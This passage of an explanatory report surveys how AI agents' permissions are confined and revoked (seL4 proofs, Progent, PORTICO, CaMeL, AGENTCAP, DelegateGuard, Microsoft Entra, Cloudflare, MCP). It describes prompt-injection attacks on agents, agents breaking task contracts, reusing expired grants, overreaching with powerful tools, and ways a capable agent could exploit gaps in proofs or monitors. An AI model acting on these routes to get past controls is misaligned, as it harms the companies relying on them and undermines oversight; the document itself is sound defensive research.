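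The theorems assume that the policy does not give the calling component complete control over any other component. They also require the policy to treat two components as one if either can send capabilities to the other, much as cooperating nodes share all their rights in a take-grant graph. The accounts agent and its sub-agent would count as one component if they could pass capabilities directly to each other.

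Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks and must not let information pass between them. An untrusted router running Linux carries the traffic. When the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager shuts the router down, removes all its access, and starts a new one with access to the other network.

The theorems cover the router but not the router manager, which has enough access to break the policy, so someone has to check the manager's code separately. The same is true of whatever component the finance manager uses to change the accounts agent's permissions. That component has to be more powerful than the agent, and a proof that confines the agent doesn't cover mistakes in it. When the component changes the policy, a new guarantee based on the new policy replaces the old one.

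The device also replaces the router at each switch instead of changing its access while it runs, so the new router keeps no data from the previous network. If the manager narrows an agent's access while the agent is working, the agent still has the data it obtained earlier.

The two access proofs took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines. Sewell and colleagues found no behaviour in seL4 that broke integrity, though an earlier proof had revealed a few access-control errors in the kernel's specification. They confirmed that one optimisation for calls between programs gives the caller too much power for developers to use it safely between components that distrust each other.

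The 2011 theorems establish limits on what a component can change but not on what it can learn. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that the kernel also controls the flow of information. Their proof again covers the actual C code, which was 8,830 lines long. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, describes a further proof connecting the compiled program to the C code, which reduces the need to trust the compiler. Timing channels are a remaining problem. Heiser (2016) says that access control cannot handle them and that they are much harder to control and analyse than storage channels.

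A kernel like seL4 could guarantee that the accounts agent reaches the bank only through the company's payment gateway. But the kernel manages memory and messages and has no representation of suppliers or a 200-dollar limit, so enforcing that limit depends on the gateway's own code.

### Proofs about forwarders and membranes

An analysis based only on permissions cannot rule out that a forwarder will hand the agent its direct reference to the bank connection, because the forwarder holds that reference and can communicate with the agent. Ruling this out requires proving a property of the forwarder's code that holds whatever the agent does.

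*Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, 2016) presents a method for proving limits on what untrusted code can do, using a simplified version of JavaScript. Earlier definitions of a capability-safe language mostly covered which objects a program could reach. This method also covers rules about how shared data may change, such as "the total paid never goes down and never exceeds 5,000 dollars". Roughly, the paper proves that if every reference given to a piece of untrusted code respects such a rule, the code can't break it.

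A year later Swasey, Garg and Dreyer produced the machine-checked specifications of the caretaker and the membrane mentioned earlier. They used an idea called *robust safety*, borrowed from research on security protocols. A component is robustly safe if its own rules hold when it runs alongside any untrusted code at all:

```
for every untrusted program C:
    running C together with the component never breaks the component's rules
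```

A programmer proves this once, without examining *C*, by showing that the component hands out only properly wrapped references. The language in these proofs lets several programs run at the same time, which matters for revocation. The payment object shown earlier checks the limit and then calls the bank. If the manager lowers the limit between those two steps, a payment allowed by the old limit still goes through. To prove the object correct, a programmer has to either treat this as a violation and add a lock, or accept it and state a weaker rule.

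These results are more useful to the finance manager than a proof about a kernel, because they could cover the payment limit itself. But they hold for small, idealised languages and don't extend to a forwarder in ordinary Python that shares a process with the agent's code.

### What a cleverer agent can change

The confinement theorems have the same general form:

```
for every program the formal model allows:
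    if the assumptions hold, the program cannot cause the forbidden effect
```

The theorem covers every request that any program could make, so it holds no matter how intelligent an AI agent is. Most other safeguards lack this property. A monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour, or a set of test attacks, may work against one agent and fail against its successor.

But a cleverer agent can look for places where the assumptions are false. An agent that searches for a rare bug in the payment gateway may find it quickly, whereas an ordinary program might run for years without hitting it. Five assumptions matter most.

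**Complete mediation.** The theorems cover only effects that pass through the kernel, the forwarder or whatever else does the checking. They also assume a complete description of the system. In the take-grant graph, the manager could prove that neither agent would ever get "pay" back, because no chain connected them to payroll. If she left out a single "take" arrow from the sub-agent to the payroll program, her proof would still be valid for the graph she drew, but in the real system the sub-agent could copy "pay" from payroll in one step.

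A proof that a model is safe applies to a real system only if the code and hardware work correctly. Bishop calls a model *safe* if it makes forbidden transfers impossible, and a system *secure* if it also implements such a model correctly. Proofs of safety are far more common than proofs of security. The gap between model and implementation is unusually small for seL4, but its proofs still assume that the processor works as its designers intended. Most agents run on much larger operating systems that have no comparable proof.

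The theorems about permissions assume **no covert channels**. How much this matters depends on what the manager is trying to prevent. If she only wants to stop payments, covert channels are a minor concern, because the bank won't pay an invoice just because a processor is running slowly. They matter more if she wants to keep the suppliers' bank details secret, because even a slow channel could carry something as short as an account number.

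**The policy must be correct.** According to seL4's white paper, the kernel's guarantees hold in a "correctly configured" system. If the policy lets the agent pay 200 dollars to anyone, the agent can pay 200 dollars to a fraudster even if the kernel and gateway are perfect. The theorems rule out everything the policy forbids, but someone still has to choose a policy that forbids the right things. This is harder when a permission has both good and bad uses, as most of the accounts agent's permissions do.

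The proofs assume that a confined program gets no help from outside the formal model, which covers only certain programs. A model of the company's own computers leaves out sub-agent B and the company's staff. Suppose the manager has limited the accounts agent to reading the ledger and writing reports. If a report persuades a clerk to pay a false invoice, the company loses the money even though the agent stayed within its permissions. Zhu and Wang's proof about revocation has a similar gap, because it assumes that every outside service reports honestly.

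## How much useful work can an agent do with fewer permissions?

The accounts agent would be safest with no permissions, but then it couldn't close the finance manager's books. Several researchers have measured how much work agents finish with narrowed permissions. In some tests the agents finished almost as much as before, but in one they failed about four tasks in five. The result depends largely on whether an agent can get another permission when it finds it needs one.

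### Why a fixed set of permissions fails

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack. The agent could not finish them if the overseer had set its permissions from the original request alone. But if she had allowed everything from the start, the agent could also follow an instruction planted in one of the emails and send the inbox to a stranger.

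Progent changes the permissions while the agent works. A language model lists the permitted tool calls, with limits on their arguments, and proposes a new list after each tool result. An ordinary program applies the new list automatically only if it permits nothing the old one didn't, much as a child token in Niyikiza's draft can't exceed its parent's permissions. Any wider list needs approval. In the example, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent automatically narrows the messaging permission to that one recipient.

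Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which the agent sometimes reads planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of policy updates widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval.

In that test, however, an automatic approver accepted every request for wider permissions. The 1.0% therefore reflects how rarely the policy-writing model proposed something harmful, and gives little evidence about the approval step. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

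### A PORTICO task, step by step

Coding agents often keep a permission for the whole task when they need it for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that grants such permissions temporarily and revokes them when the step is over.

PORTICO works from a task contract written before the agent starts. The contract lists the agent's starting permissions, the extra ones it may request, the events that end them, and the things it may never do. In the main example, a programmer wants an agent to add an optional timeout setting to a program, which requires passing the setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`.

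1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
2. It tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids access to that file.
3. It requests access to the serialization file, which the contract makes available on request. PORTICO creates capabilities for reading and editing the file and adds them to the agent's tools. The request alone doesn't open anything.
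4. The agent uses the new capabilities to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO revokes the capabilities and removes them from the agent's tools.
6. The agent tries an old capability again, and PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO acts only on events from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a person's approval. The agent cannot extend a grant by writing that it still needs the file, or end one by announcing that it has finished. After PORTICO revokes a permission, the agent needs a new trusted event to regain it.

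A forwarder with an off switch could do the same job as PORTICO's capabilities. PORTICO adds a rule for when to use the switch, so no overseer has to notice a problem first.

### What PORTICO's restrictions cost

Santos-Grueiro's main test of useful work had 37 small coding tasks. An agent using Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, attempted each task five times under each arrangement.

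| Permissions | Runs that succeeded | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% |
| Broad fixed list | 97% | 92% |
| Narrow fixed set | 21% | 100% |
| Narrow set plus temporary grants | 87% | 100% |

The narrow fixed set failed so often because many tasks needed a neighbouring file at some point. Temporary grants recovered most of the lost work. The two scores of 100% are less impressive than they look, because the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what the scorer counted as a violation.

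The broad fixed list did not reduce the agent's useful work, but it gave little protection. In 17 other scenarios, Santos-Grueiro placed forbidden files and services where the agent might try to use them. The agent broke the contract in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with the broad list, and in none with PORTICO.

To measure the effect of revocation alone, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse its temporary permission, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. PORTICO also blocked all six attempts by a model to change files, alter a project's version history or contact an outside server after the grant had ended. All six took effect in the version without revocation. These results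 follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the code works.

Revocation reduced task completion in some tests on real software. Santos-Grueiro wrote 14 contracts for open-source Python projects such as Flask and Requests. In the main runs, the agent completed all 14 tasks without a violation under every arrangement, including full access, so PORTICO made no difference to completion or violations. In a further set of runs covering 42 combinations of contract and model setup, the agent succeeded in 31 with revocation and in all 42 without it.

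The 11 failures came from contracts that ended a permission too early or offered no way to get it back, and from agents that didn't ask again. A passing test is a fairly clear sign that a coding step is over, but bookkeeping has fewer signs like that. If the accounts agent lost access to the bank statements after matching the last payment, a late invoice would leave it stuck until somebody restored access.

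Qwen3-Coder is much weaker than the best current models, which might be better at requesting the permissions they need. Santos-Grueiro tried three newer models on three tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 finished all three with PORTICO. Gemini 3.5 Flash finished all three with full access but only one with narrow permissions, whether or not PORTICO revoked the temporary ones. Three tasks are too few to show whether stronger models lose less work when their permissions are narrowed.

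The other suites are small too, and their tasks come from the same person who designed the monitor. Santos-Grueiro wrote the contracts by hand and didn't measure how long that took. The tests also exclude any agent that bypasses the monitor, so they measure how restrictions affect an agent's work only when the agent doesn't get around them.

### Setting permissions from the task description

Writing a contract for every task would be slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a quicker method, in which a classifier reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the agent needs. The agent receives a permission only if the classifier selects it and the department's role allows it. Fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations. The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 tasks from an invented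 company and tested on another 100.

Noyan gives each permission one, two or three points according to its risk, and all the permissions together total 31 points. The department roles alone removed 27.9% of these points on an average task. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

Those figures also count it as a success when a permission that the agent needed is removed, which happened in 23 of the 100 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan tried as an alternative classifier, withheld a needed permission in only 11 tasks. But it granted an unnecessary one in 42, compared with 23 for the small classifier. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning at least 90% of the permissions it grants are needed. No version met both conditions.

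The fixed rules made no difference while the small classifier was working. If an attacker got around the classifier, the rules would remove some dangerous access in three departments, but they would also block 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. One rule bans web requests by any agent that can read uploaded files. The data-analysis role included both permissions, so the rule removed web access from every task in that department. All 28 blocked data-analysis tasks needed web requests, and none needed uploaded files.

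Noyan proposes improving these rules by waiting until an agent has used one of the two permissions and then refusing the other. Of the 57 legitimate tasks that the fixed rules blocked, 56 didn't need both permissions, so this version would have allowed them. Noyan hasn't tested it. No agent carried out the 100 test tasks either, so failures from missing permissions are likely rather than observed.

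When a request is too vague to settle the permissions, the system can ask the user. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) introduces PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of a task and opens a permission dialog for any call the wording doesn't cover. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) reports that PAuth authorised 71 of 100 tasks in their original wording without asking, and all 100 after the researchers made the wording more precise. The user therefore does some of the work, either by writing more exact instructions or by answering questions.

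### Checking where a value came from

The accounts agent needs permission to pay invoices, but that permission doesn't distinguish a payee the manager chose from one a stranger supplied. Google DeepMind's CaMeL was an early attempt to make that distinction. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, welcomed it as an important advance because it treats the language model as an untrusted part of a larger system.

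The capabilities in CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") are labels on data, and they don't give anyone access to anything. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the output of every function call carries two labels, *Sources*, which records where the value came from, and *Readers*, which lists who may see it. CaMeL uses them to decide whether a value may go to a particular tool. For instance, a rule could refuse a payment if the account number came from a stranger's email.

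Tracking labels restricts how an agent can work. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL tracks them with its own Python interpreter, which doesn't let an agent define functions.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines a similar check with capabilities in the usual sense. To send money under the paper's banking policy, an agent must state its purpose and already hold a valid token for reading the balance. The payee must also appear in trusted information, such as the user's request. If the agent passes every check, it receives a token that allows one payment and expires after 30 seconds.

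AGENTCAP also narrows an agent's access automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8, and each refused request multiplies it by 0.7. Three refusals in a row reduce the score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second refusal and loses all its permissions after the third.

The trust score recovers slowly, because each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so an agent whose first request failed would have to make 79 normal calls before it could pay anyone. A company might accept that delay after an attack, but it would be a heavy penalty for an honest mistake.

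Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o as the agent's model, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On the 97 tasks without attacks, the agent completed three fewer with GPT-4o and seven fewer with GPT-5.4. They ran each test only once, so the difference between three and seven may be due to chance.

Suresh and Gao also ran Progent with GPT-4o on the same 97 tasks. The agent completed 79 without protection, 76 with AGENTCAP and 66 with Progent, and the two systems let through about the same share of attacks. Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's generated policies often allowed only the values that the policy-writing model had predicted. But the comparison gave AGENTCAP an advantage, because they wrote its policies by hand after reading the test's task descriptions, while Progent generated its own during each task.

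### Narrowing access along a chain of agents

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) restricts what each agent in a chain may do with particular kinds of data. Each permission specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many times agents may delegate it further. Delegation can only narrow a permission. Revoking a permission also revokes those delegated from it, as Karp argued it should.

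Suppose an agent summarises a confidential contract and asks a sub-agent to format the summary. The sub-agent may send the result only to the user. If it tries to follow a planted instruction to send confidential clauses to someone else, DelegateGuard blocks the attempt, but the user still gets the summary.

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a simple list of permitted destinations. In ten cases the list allowed an action that DelegateGuard blocked. In five of these, a sub-agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, the action sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

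In a longer test, agents based on a small model exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal. Confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless versions of the workflows.

All nine leaks came from code reviews, where the agent's job was to post public comments. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if it ignores the content of messages. It cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret, so it has to allow both or neither.

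A filter that reads the messages can tell the two apart, but the one tested was much more disruptive than narrower permissions. It stopped all the leaks by blocking every message that contained confidential material. Many workflows were meant to deliver that material to the right person, and only 20% of legitimate workflows finished.

### The same request under broad and narrow permissions

It is hard to tell from separate runs how much a restriction helped, because a model may choose a harmful action in one run and a harmless one in the next. Hagverdiyev avoids this problem by recording one request from a model that has just read a planted instruction. A test program then submits that request under both broad and narrow permissions, restoring the same starting conditions each time. Hagverdiyev calls this method paired replay.

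Five small models produced 2,054 requests outside their assigned tasks across 128 scenarios. With broad permissions, 1,649 of them took effect. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, so they don't count as requests that narrow permissions stopped. With narrow permissions, none of the 2,054 took effect, and the services accepted all 2,463 requests that the models' tasks allowed.

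Hagverdiyev points out that any correctly working check would produce the zero. The models' behavior after a refusal is more useful to know. Depending on the model, between 54% and 100% of the next decisions were safe, meaning the model either made a permitted request that worked or made no further tool call. But a model that gave up would also count as safe, and nobody checked whether the final answers were correct.

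In a smaller test on complete tasks from AgentDojo, the agent finished 9 of 24 harmless runs with broad permissions and 9 of 24 with narrow ones. Most runs failed under both, often because the model wrote malformed requests, so a small loss from narrowing would have been hard to detect.

### Which work is lost

The figures below come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate restrictions on agents' permissions. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

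| System | Who sets the permissions | When they change | Legitimate work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model; expansions need approval | After each tool result | 13 of 97 tasks, in Suresh and Gao's test |
| PORTICO | The author of the task contract | On request, and when a step ends | 10 percentage points on small coding tasks |
| Noyan's classifier | A small model that reads the task | Only before the task starts | 23 of 100 tasks lacked a needed permission |
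| AGENTCAP | The author of each application's policy | At every call | 3 or 7 of 97 tasks |
| DelegateGuard | Templates that someone wrote in advance | When an agent delegates or an overseer revokes | None of 45 workflows |
| Paired replay | The researcher, for each task | Never | None found, but answers unchecked |

Restricting an agent's permissions mostly disrupts work that nobody foresaw. The agent can usually still complete routine tasks with known files, tools and recipients. It is more likely to fail when it needs something else halfway through, has to return to a finished step, or encounters a legitimate value that the policy's author didn't expect. In PORTICO's tests, agents most often lost work because precautions against planted instructions also blocked harmless files nearby.

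With fewer permissions, the accounts agent should still match ordinary invoices almost as well. It would probably need help correcting last month's books or dealing with a supplier that has changed banks. The manager may not regret the delay over the supplier, because a fraudster would also ask her to send money to a new account.

Some work is lost under narrower permissions because agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between a more powerful tool and a weaker one that was sufficient. Six of the 11 agents chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. If an overseer removes that tool, the agent can still finish the task, but only if it tries the weaker one.

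Training can help an agent do more useful work with fewer permissions. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to use no more access than each task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. Such training could greatly reduce the amount of useful work lost when permissions are narrowed, but it doesn't replace enforcement.

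### Who writes the policy

Someone has to decide which permissions the agent needs, and none of the studies measured how long this would take a company. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates were enough for 70 test tasks, so a company might manage with one template for each kind of work, such as matching invoices or preparing a report. But real work is likely to vary more than tasks that one researcher designed.

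Even a manager who knows exactly what a task requires may have to choose between different sets of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions for their online services. More than one minimal set of permissions would work for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of those on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services. The alternatives always authorise different operations. For example, an agent might be able to fetch an invoice with access to either a whole mailbox or a whole shared drive. The manager can't decide between them by following the usual advice to grant the least access possible.

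Experiments can help show which permissions an agent needs. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that removes tools from an agent, checks whether it can still do its tasks, and uses the results to build narrower roles. The system cut the permissions in each role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of their tasks with the permissions that remained. A company could test its own agent in a similar way on last month's invoices, using a copy of the ledger and a simulated bank.

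Language models can write policies much faster than people, but tests by Noyan and by Suresh and Gao show that they make both kinds of mistake. It seems sensible to let a model narrow permissions within limits a person has set and to require approval for anything wider, as Progent already does. If only 6% of updates need approval, the manager may have time to read each request properly, although Shi and colleagues warn that users may still approve the wrong ones.

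### What happens when the policy is wrong

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the effect of policy mistakes while leaving the monitor unchanged. With a correct policy, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate tasks. When they added one external destination for convenience, 30 of the attacks succeeded. When they left out the permission to send data, all 45 legitimate tasks failed. Some other mistakes, such as granting an operation that no agent used, had no effect.

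PORTICO depends just as much on its contract. When Santos-Grueiro changed the timeout contract so that the agent could request the forbidden packaging notes, PORTICO granted the request. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AGENTCAP involved arguments the policy didn't protect or sources it failed to mark as untrusted.

A policy may also fail to limit how often an agent can repeat an action. In an early trial by Hagverdiyev, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and its narrow permissions allowed both.

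Software can find some mistakes in a permission policy before an agent starts. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks policies for contradictions. In their own customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission for deletion and another made that permission incompatible with deletion. The program can also identify dangerous combinations of permissions, but it can't determine which suppliers a company actually uses.

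The manager will usually hear about it if a policy is too narrow, because the agent stops or asks for help, but one that is too broad may cause no visible problem until someone exploits it, since the monitor approves every request. She therefore has good reason to start with too few permissions, provided that the agent can ask for more and someone is available to answer. If nobody is, a refusal on Friday evening could hold up the work for most of the three days she has left to close the books.

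## Who can cut back an agent's permissions today, and with what tools?

As of December 2026, the finance manager would probably have to ask somebody else to withdraw the permissions she no longer wants the accounts agent to have. An IT administrator runs the system that issues the agent's tokens, outside providers run the services that accept them, and a developer maintains the harness that carries out the tool calls. Each of them can restrict the agent in a different way, but many of the products meant to help them do so are new or unfinished.

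### Microsoft's plan for agents that become riskier

Many companies manage staff accounts with Microsoft Entra, which issues the tokens that people and programs use to reach company data. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced on 19 October that Microsoft would add ways to limit an agent's access while the agent is working.

One of them, Dynamic Permissions, would give an agent access only for its task and only until the task ends. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), company rules and the rights of the employee who sponsors the agent set the upper limit on that access. If a clerk who can't edit payroll records sponsors the accounts agent, the agent can't edit them either. The company can also restrict the agent further without reducing the clerk's own access.

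Microsoft would also give each agent a risk score and update it continuously, using signals from accounts, data, devices, cloud services and the network. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or company intended. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists several responses to a rising score:

- The agent can still read data but no longer change it.
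- It can reach less data and fewer parts of the network.
- Its temporary permissions end early.
- Its more consequential actions wait for a person's approval.

At the highest levels of risk, the company can isolate the agent or stop it.

The first response is almost exactly what the finance manager wants, and she wouldn't have to notice the odd payments herself. But it would help only if the score rose when the agent paid unfamiliar suppliers. A company that takes on new suppliers every week may struggle to distinguish those payments from ordinary work.

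Microsoft also announced Guardian Agents, AI agents that would do part of the overseer's job by investigating changes in risk and containing other agents. A Guardian Agent would need the power to restrict other agents, so the company would have to protect it at least as carefully as the `control` object in the earlier payment example.

### What a Microsoft customer could use by December

Entra already had a simpler control. Microsoft says Entra issues a token only after the agent meets the conditions in the company's policies. For agents, the only condition available is a risk level of low, medium or high, and a built-in policy blocks every agent rated high. Microsoft warns that without a blocking policy, Entra may record an agent as high-risk but keep giving it tokens.

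This control is too broad for the finance manager, because blocking the accounts agent would also stop the bookkeeping. It also takes effect only when the agent requests a token, so a token it already has may keep working until it expires.

Microsoft notes that a policy for "all agent identities" doesn't cover agent users, a separate kind of account that gives an agent human-like access to mailboxes, calendars and documents. An administrator could easily miss this gap. If the accounts agent reads the department's mail through an agent user, the administrator needs a second policy to cover it.

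Microsoft released Dynamic Permissions in Entra as a preview on 17 November 2026, and Bradley (2026) examined it that morning in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*. An administrator could group resources into a catalogue and turn on a feature that looks for excessive permissions and removes them. This is useful, but much less than the October announcement described, because it cuts back an agent's excess access rather than starting the agent with none and granting permissions for one task.

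The preview also didn't support many of the resources that Bradley tried, and some applications returned only "Unable to check". He expected hardly anyone to adopt it in that state. An empty list of findings is weak evidence that the accounts agent has only the access it needs, since Entra may not have been able to check the relevant system.

Administrators could also use the preview to forbid an agent from holding two particular roles together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. They can import up to 1,000 such rules from a file. But the rules apply to each identity separately, so if the accounts agent holds one role and its sub-agent holds the other, together they can still create an invoice and approve its payment.

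Two other previews may be more useful to the finance manager. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) began letting administrators give an agent its own identity and security role in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. An administrator could then change the accounts agent's role without affecting payroll, and the records would show which changes the agent had made.

In November Microsoft (2026) extended just-in-time access to AI agents, so an agent can receive a role when it needs one instead of holding it permanently. On 3 December Microsoft (2026) listed a public preview of the same arrangement for roles inside applications. If the agent's payment role lapsed every evening, the manager would only have to make sure nobody renewed it.

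| Microsoft control | Status |
|---|---|
| Block agents rated high-risk | Available |
| Separate database role for an agent | Public preview, August 2026 |
| Find and remove excessive permissions | Preview, November 2026, with many resources unsupported |
| Just-in-time roles for agents | Preview, November 2026 |
| Risk score with graded responses | Reportedly in private preview in October 2026, with wider release planned for November |
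| Guardian Agents | Announced in October 2026 without a release date |

Digital Matters notes that the information about the private preview came from the news site GeekWire, because Microsoft's October posts gave no release status. The new risk controls require either a Microsoft 365 E7 licence, which costs 99 dollars per user per month, or a combination of two other products. Many small organisations will therefore have to manage without them.

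A basic inventory of agents is cheaper, since Microsoft includes it in its plans for small businesses. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for keeping track of them, between the system's launch in May and mid-November. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents have narrow permissions, because a registered agent can still have far too much access.

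### How Cloudflare would make each grant smaller

A risk score depends on judging whether an agent's behaviour looks wrong. In August 2026, Cloudflare, which carries and filters internet traffic for other companies, proposed relying less on that judgement. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock argues that an attacker can use the same text to mislead an agent and to influence any guess about its intentions. He would rather restrict the agent's access tightly so that there is less to judge.

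Somebody first writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system compares the template with the permissions of the person who requested it and of the service that runs the agent. It keeps only what all three allow:

```
ceiling = template ∩ requester's permissions ∩ agent service's permissions
```

Suppose the template for paying invoices allows $5,000 per payment and the agent service allows $10,000, but the clerk who starts the task may pay only $1,000. The agent's ceiling is then $1,000. Rules set by the company and the owners of the data can lower it further. During the task, the agent can ask for less than the ceiling but never for more.

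The agent's token expires no later than the task does. Using it also requires proof of possession of a private key that the harness holds and the model never sees. OAuth's usual form of this proof covers only the web address and the type of request, not the payee or the amount, so Silverlock has the harness finalize the complete request before anyone checks it, and then carry out exactly that request.

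The most unusual part is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions when something happens that the template's author listed in advance. Silverlock illustrates it with an agent much like the accounts agent, which compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night:

1. The agent starts with permission to fetch the report, read both ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team. Everything expires after ten minutes.
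2. The agent fetches the report. The harness holds it back because it contains protected data.
3. The harness and the network controls withdraw access to the processor and its support desk, and each confirms that it has done so. Only then does the model receive the report.
4. The agent reads the ledgers. One entry contains a planted instruction to send the full account history to the support desk, but the agent no longer has permission to contact it.

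The order of the second and third steps matters because the ratchet has to revoke a permission before the agent sees the data that would make that permission dangerous. PORTICO, by contrast, revokes a permission once a step is over. The agent gets the report only after every confirmation has arrived, which also guards against the fault that Liu, Yu and Zhang demonstrated, in which a receiver acknowledged a revocation that never reached its gateways.

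The agent can't hide data in its summary either, because the summary has a fixed format that allows totals and statuses but no free text. This is a practical version of Lampson's masking.

If the ratchet went too far, neither the finance manager nor anyone else could restore a permission during the task under Silverlock's design. The company would have to authorise a new task, kept separate from the old one. Silverlock expects coarse rules to block harmless work too. Someone can use the log of refusals to improve the template, but changes apply only to later tasks, so an attacker can't gain access by repeating a request until it looks normal.

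The ratchet also responds only to listed events, so it would do nothing about payments to strange suppliers unless the template's author had anticipated them. In that case, a strict payee list might have prevented the payments.

Silverlock presents a reference architecture for engineers to build from, but gives no measurements of how well it contains agents. Standards exist for issuing narrow tokens and tying them to keys, but not for the ratchet or for coordinating the harness with the network. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the design because it sells the kind of network platform a company could run it on.

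### Agents that serve several people

Cloudflare's model assumes that each task has one set of permissions, fixed before the task starts. Silverlock says he isn't comfortable claiming that anyone can yet build complete access control for an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

Suppose the finance manager and a junior clerk use the accounts agent in a shared chat, and only the manager may see salaries. The agent reads the salary file to answer the manager's question, and then the clerk asks why staff costs rose in March. A full answer could reveal somebody's salary. But if the agent may use only what both of them can see, it can't help the manager properly in that chat.

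Revoking access to the file after the first answer wouldn't solve this, because the salaries are already in the model's context. The software could also store the manager's answer and reuse it for the clerk without reading the file again.

One possible solution is to label data, much as CaMeL does, with the permissions under which the agent obtained it, and check the labels before each answer. But a model mixes many pieces of data when it writes a sentence, and nobody can rely on it to keep the labels attached. Silverlock cites *CI-Work*, a test of simulated office work in which models violated privacy rules in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Until someone finds a better method, a company can run a separate agent for each person or limit a shared agent to what everyone may see.

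### What a server can withdraw under the Model Context Protocol

Agents often connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The protocol's 28 July 2026 revision tightened its rules on authorisation.

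Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes these rules optional. A server that follows them must refuse invalid or expired tokens and accept only tokens issued for it, so the accounts agent can't use its ledger token at the bank. If a valid token lacks a scope the request needs, the server should refuse the request and name the missing scope.

A server can use this to narrow an agent's access during a task, because it may decide which scopes a request needs from the request's details and context. Suppose the agent's token allows it to read and post ledger entries, and at noon the accounting service starts requiring an extra scope for posting:

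1. The agent tries to post an entry. The server refuses and names the extra scope.
2. The agent's software asks the authorization server for a new token with the old scopes and the extra one.
3. The authorization server refuses. The agent can still read the ledger but can no longer post to it.

The second step shows a weakness from the manager's point of view. The protocol details how software can ask for more access after a refusal, and software acting for a user should try, but there is no procedure for reducing the scopes of a token an agent already holds. If the authorization server asks a clerk to approve the request and the clerk clicks "yes" out of habit, the agent regains the access the accounting service had just withheld.

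Model Context Protocol doesn't specify how the authorization server works internally, so each company or its provider has to decide how long tokens last, who may revoke them and how quickly a server is notified of a revocation. Silverlock adds that the protocol doesn't set rules for individual tools or their arguments, so the harness or the server has to enforce a rule such as a 200-dollar limit.

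The rules also don't apply to servers that run on the agent's own machine and communicate with it directly. These servers get their credentials from their local environment. If an employee starts one from her own account, it may get access to her credentials, which brings back the problem of ambient authority.

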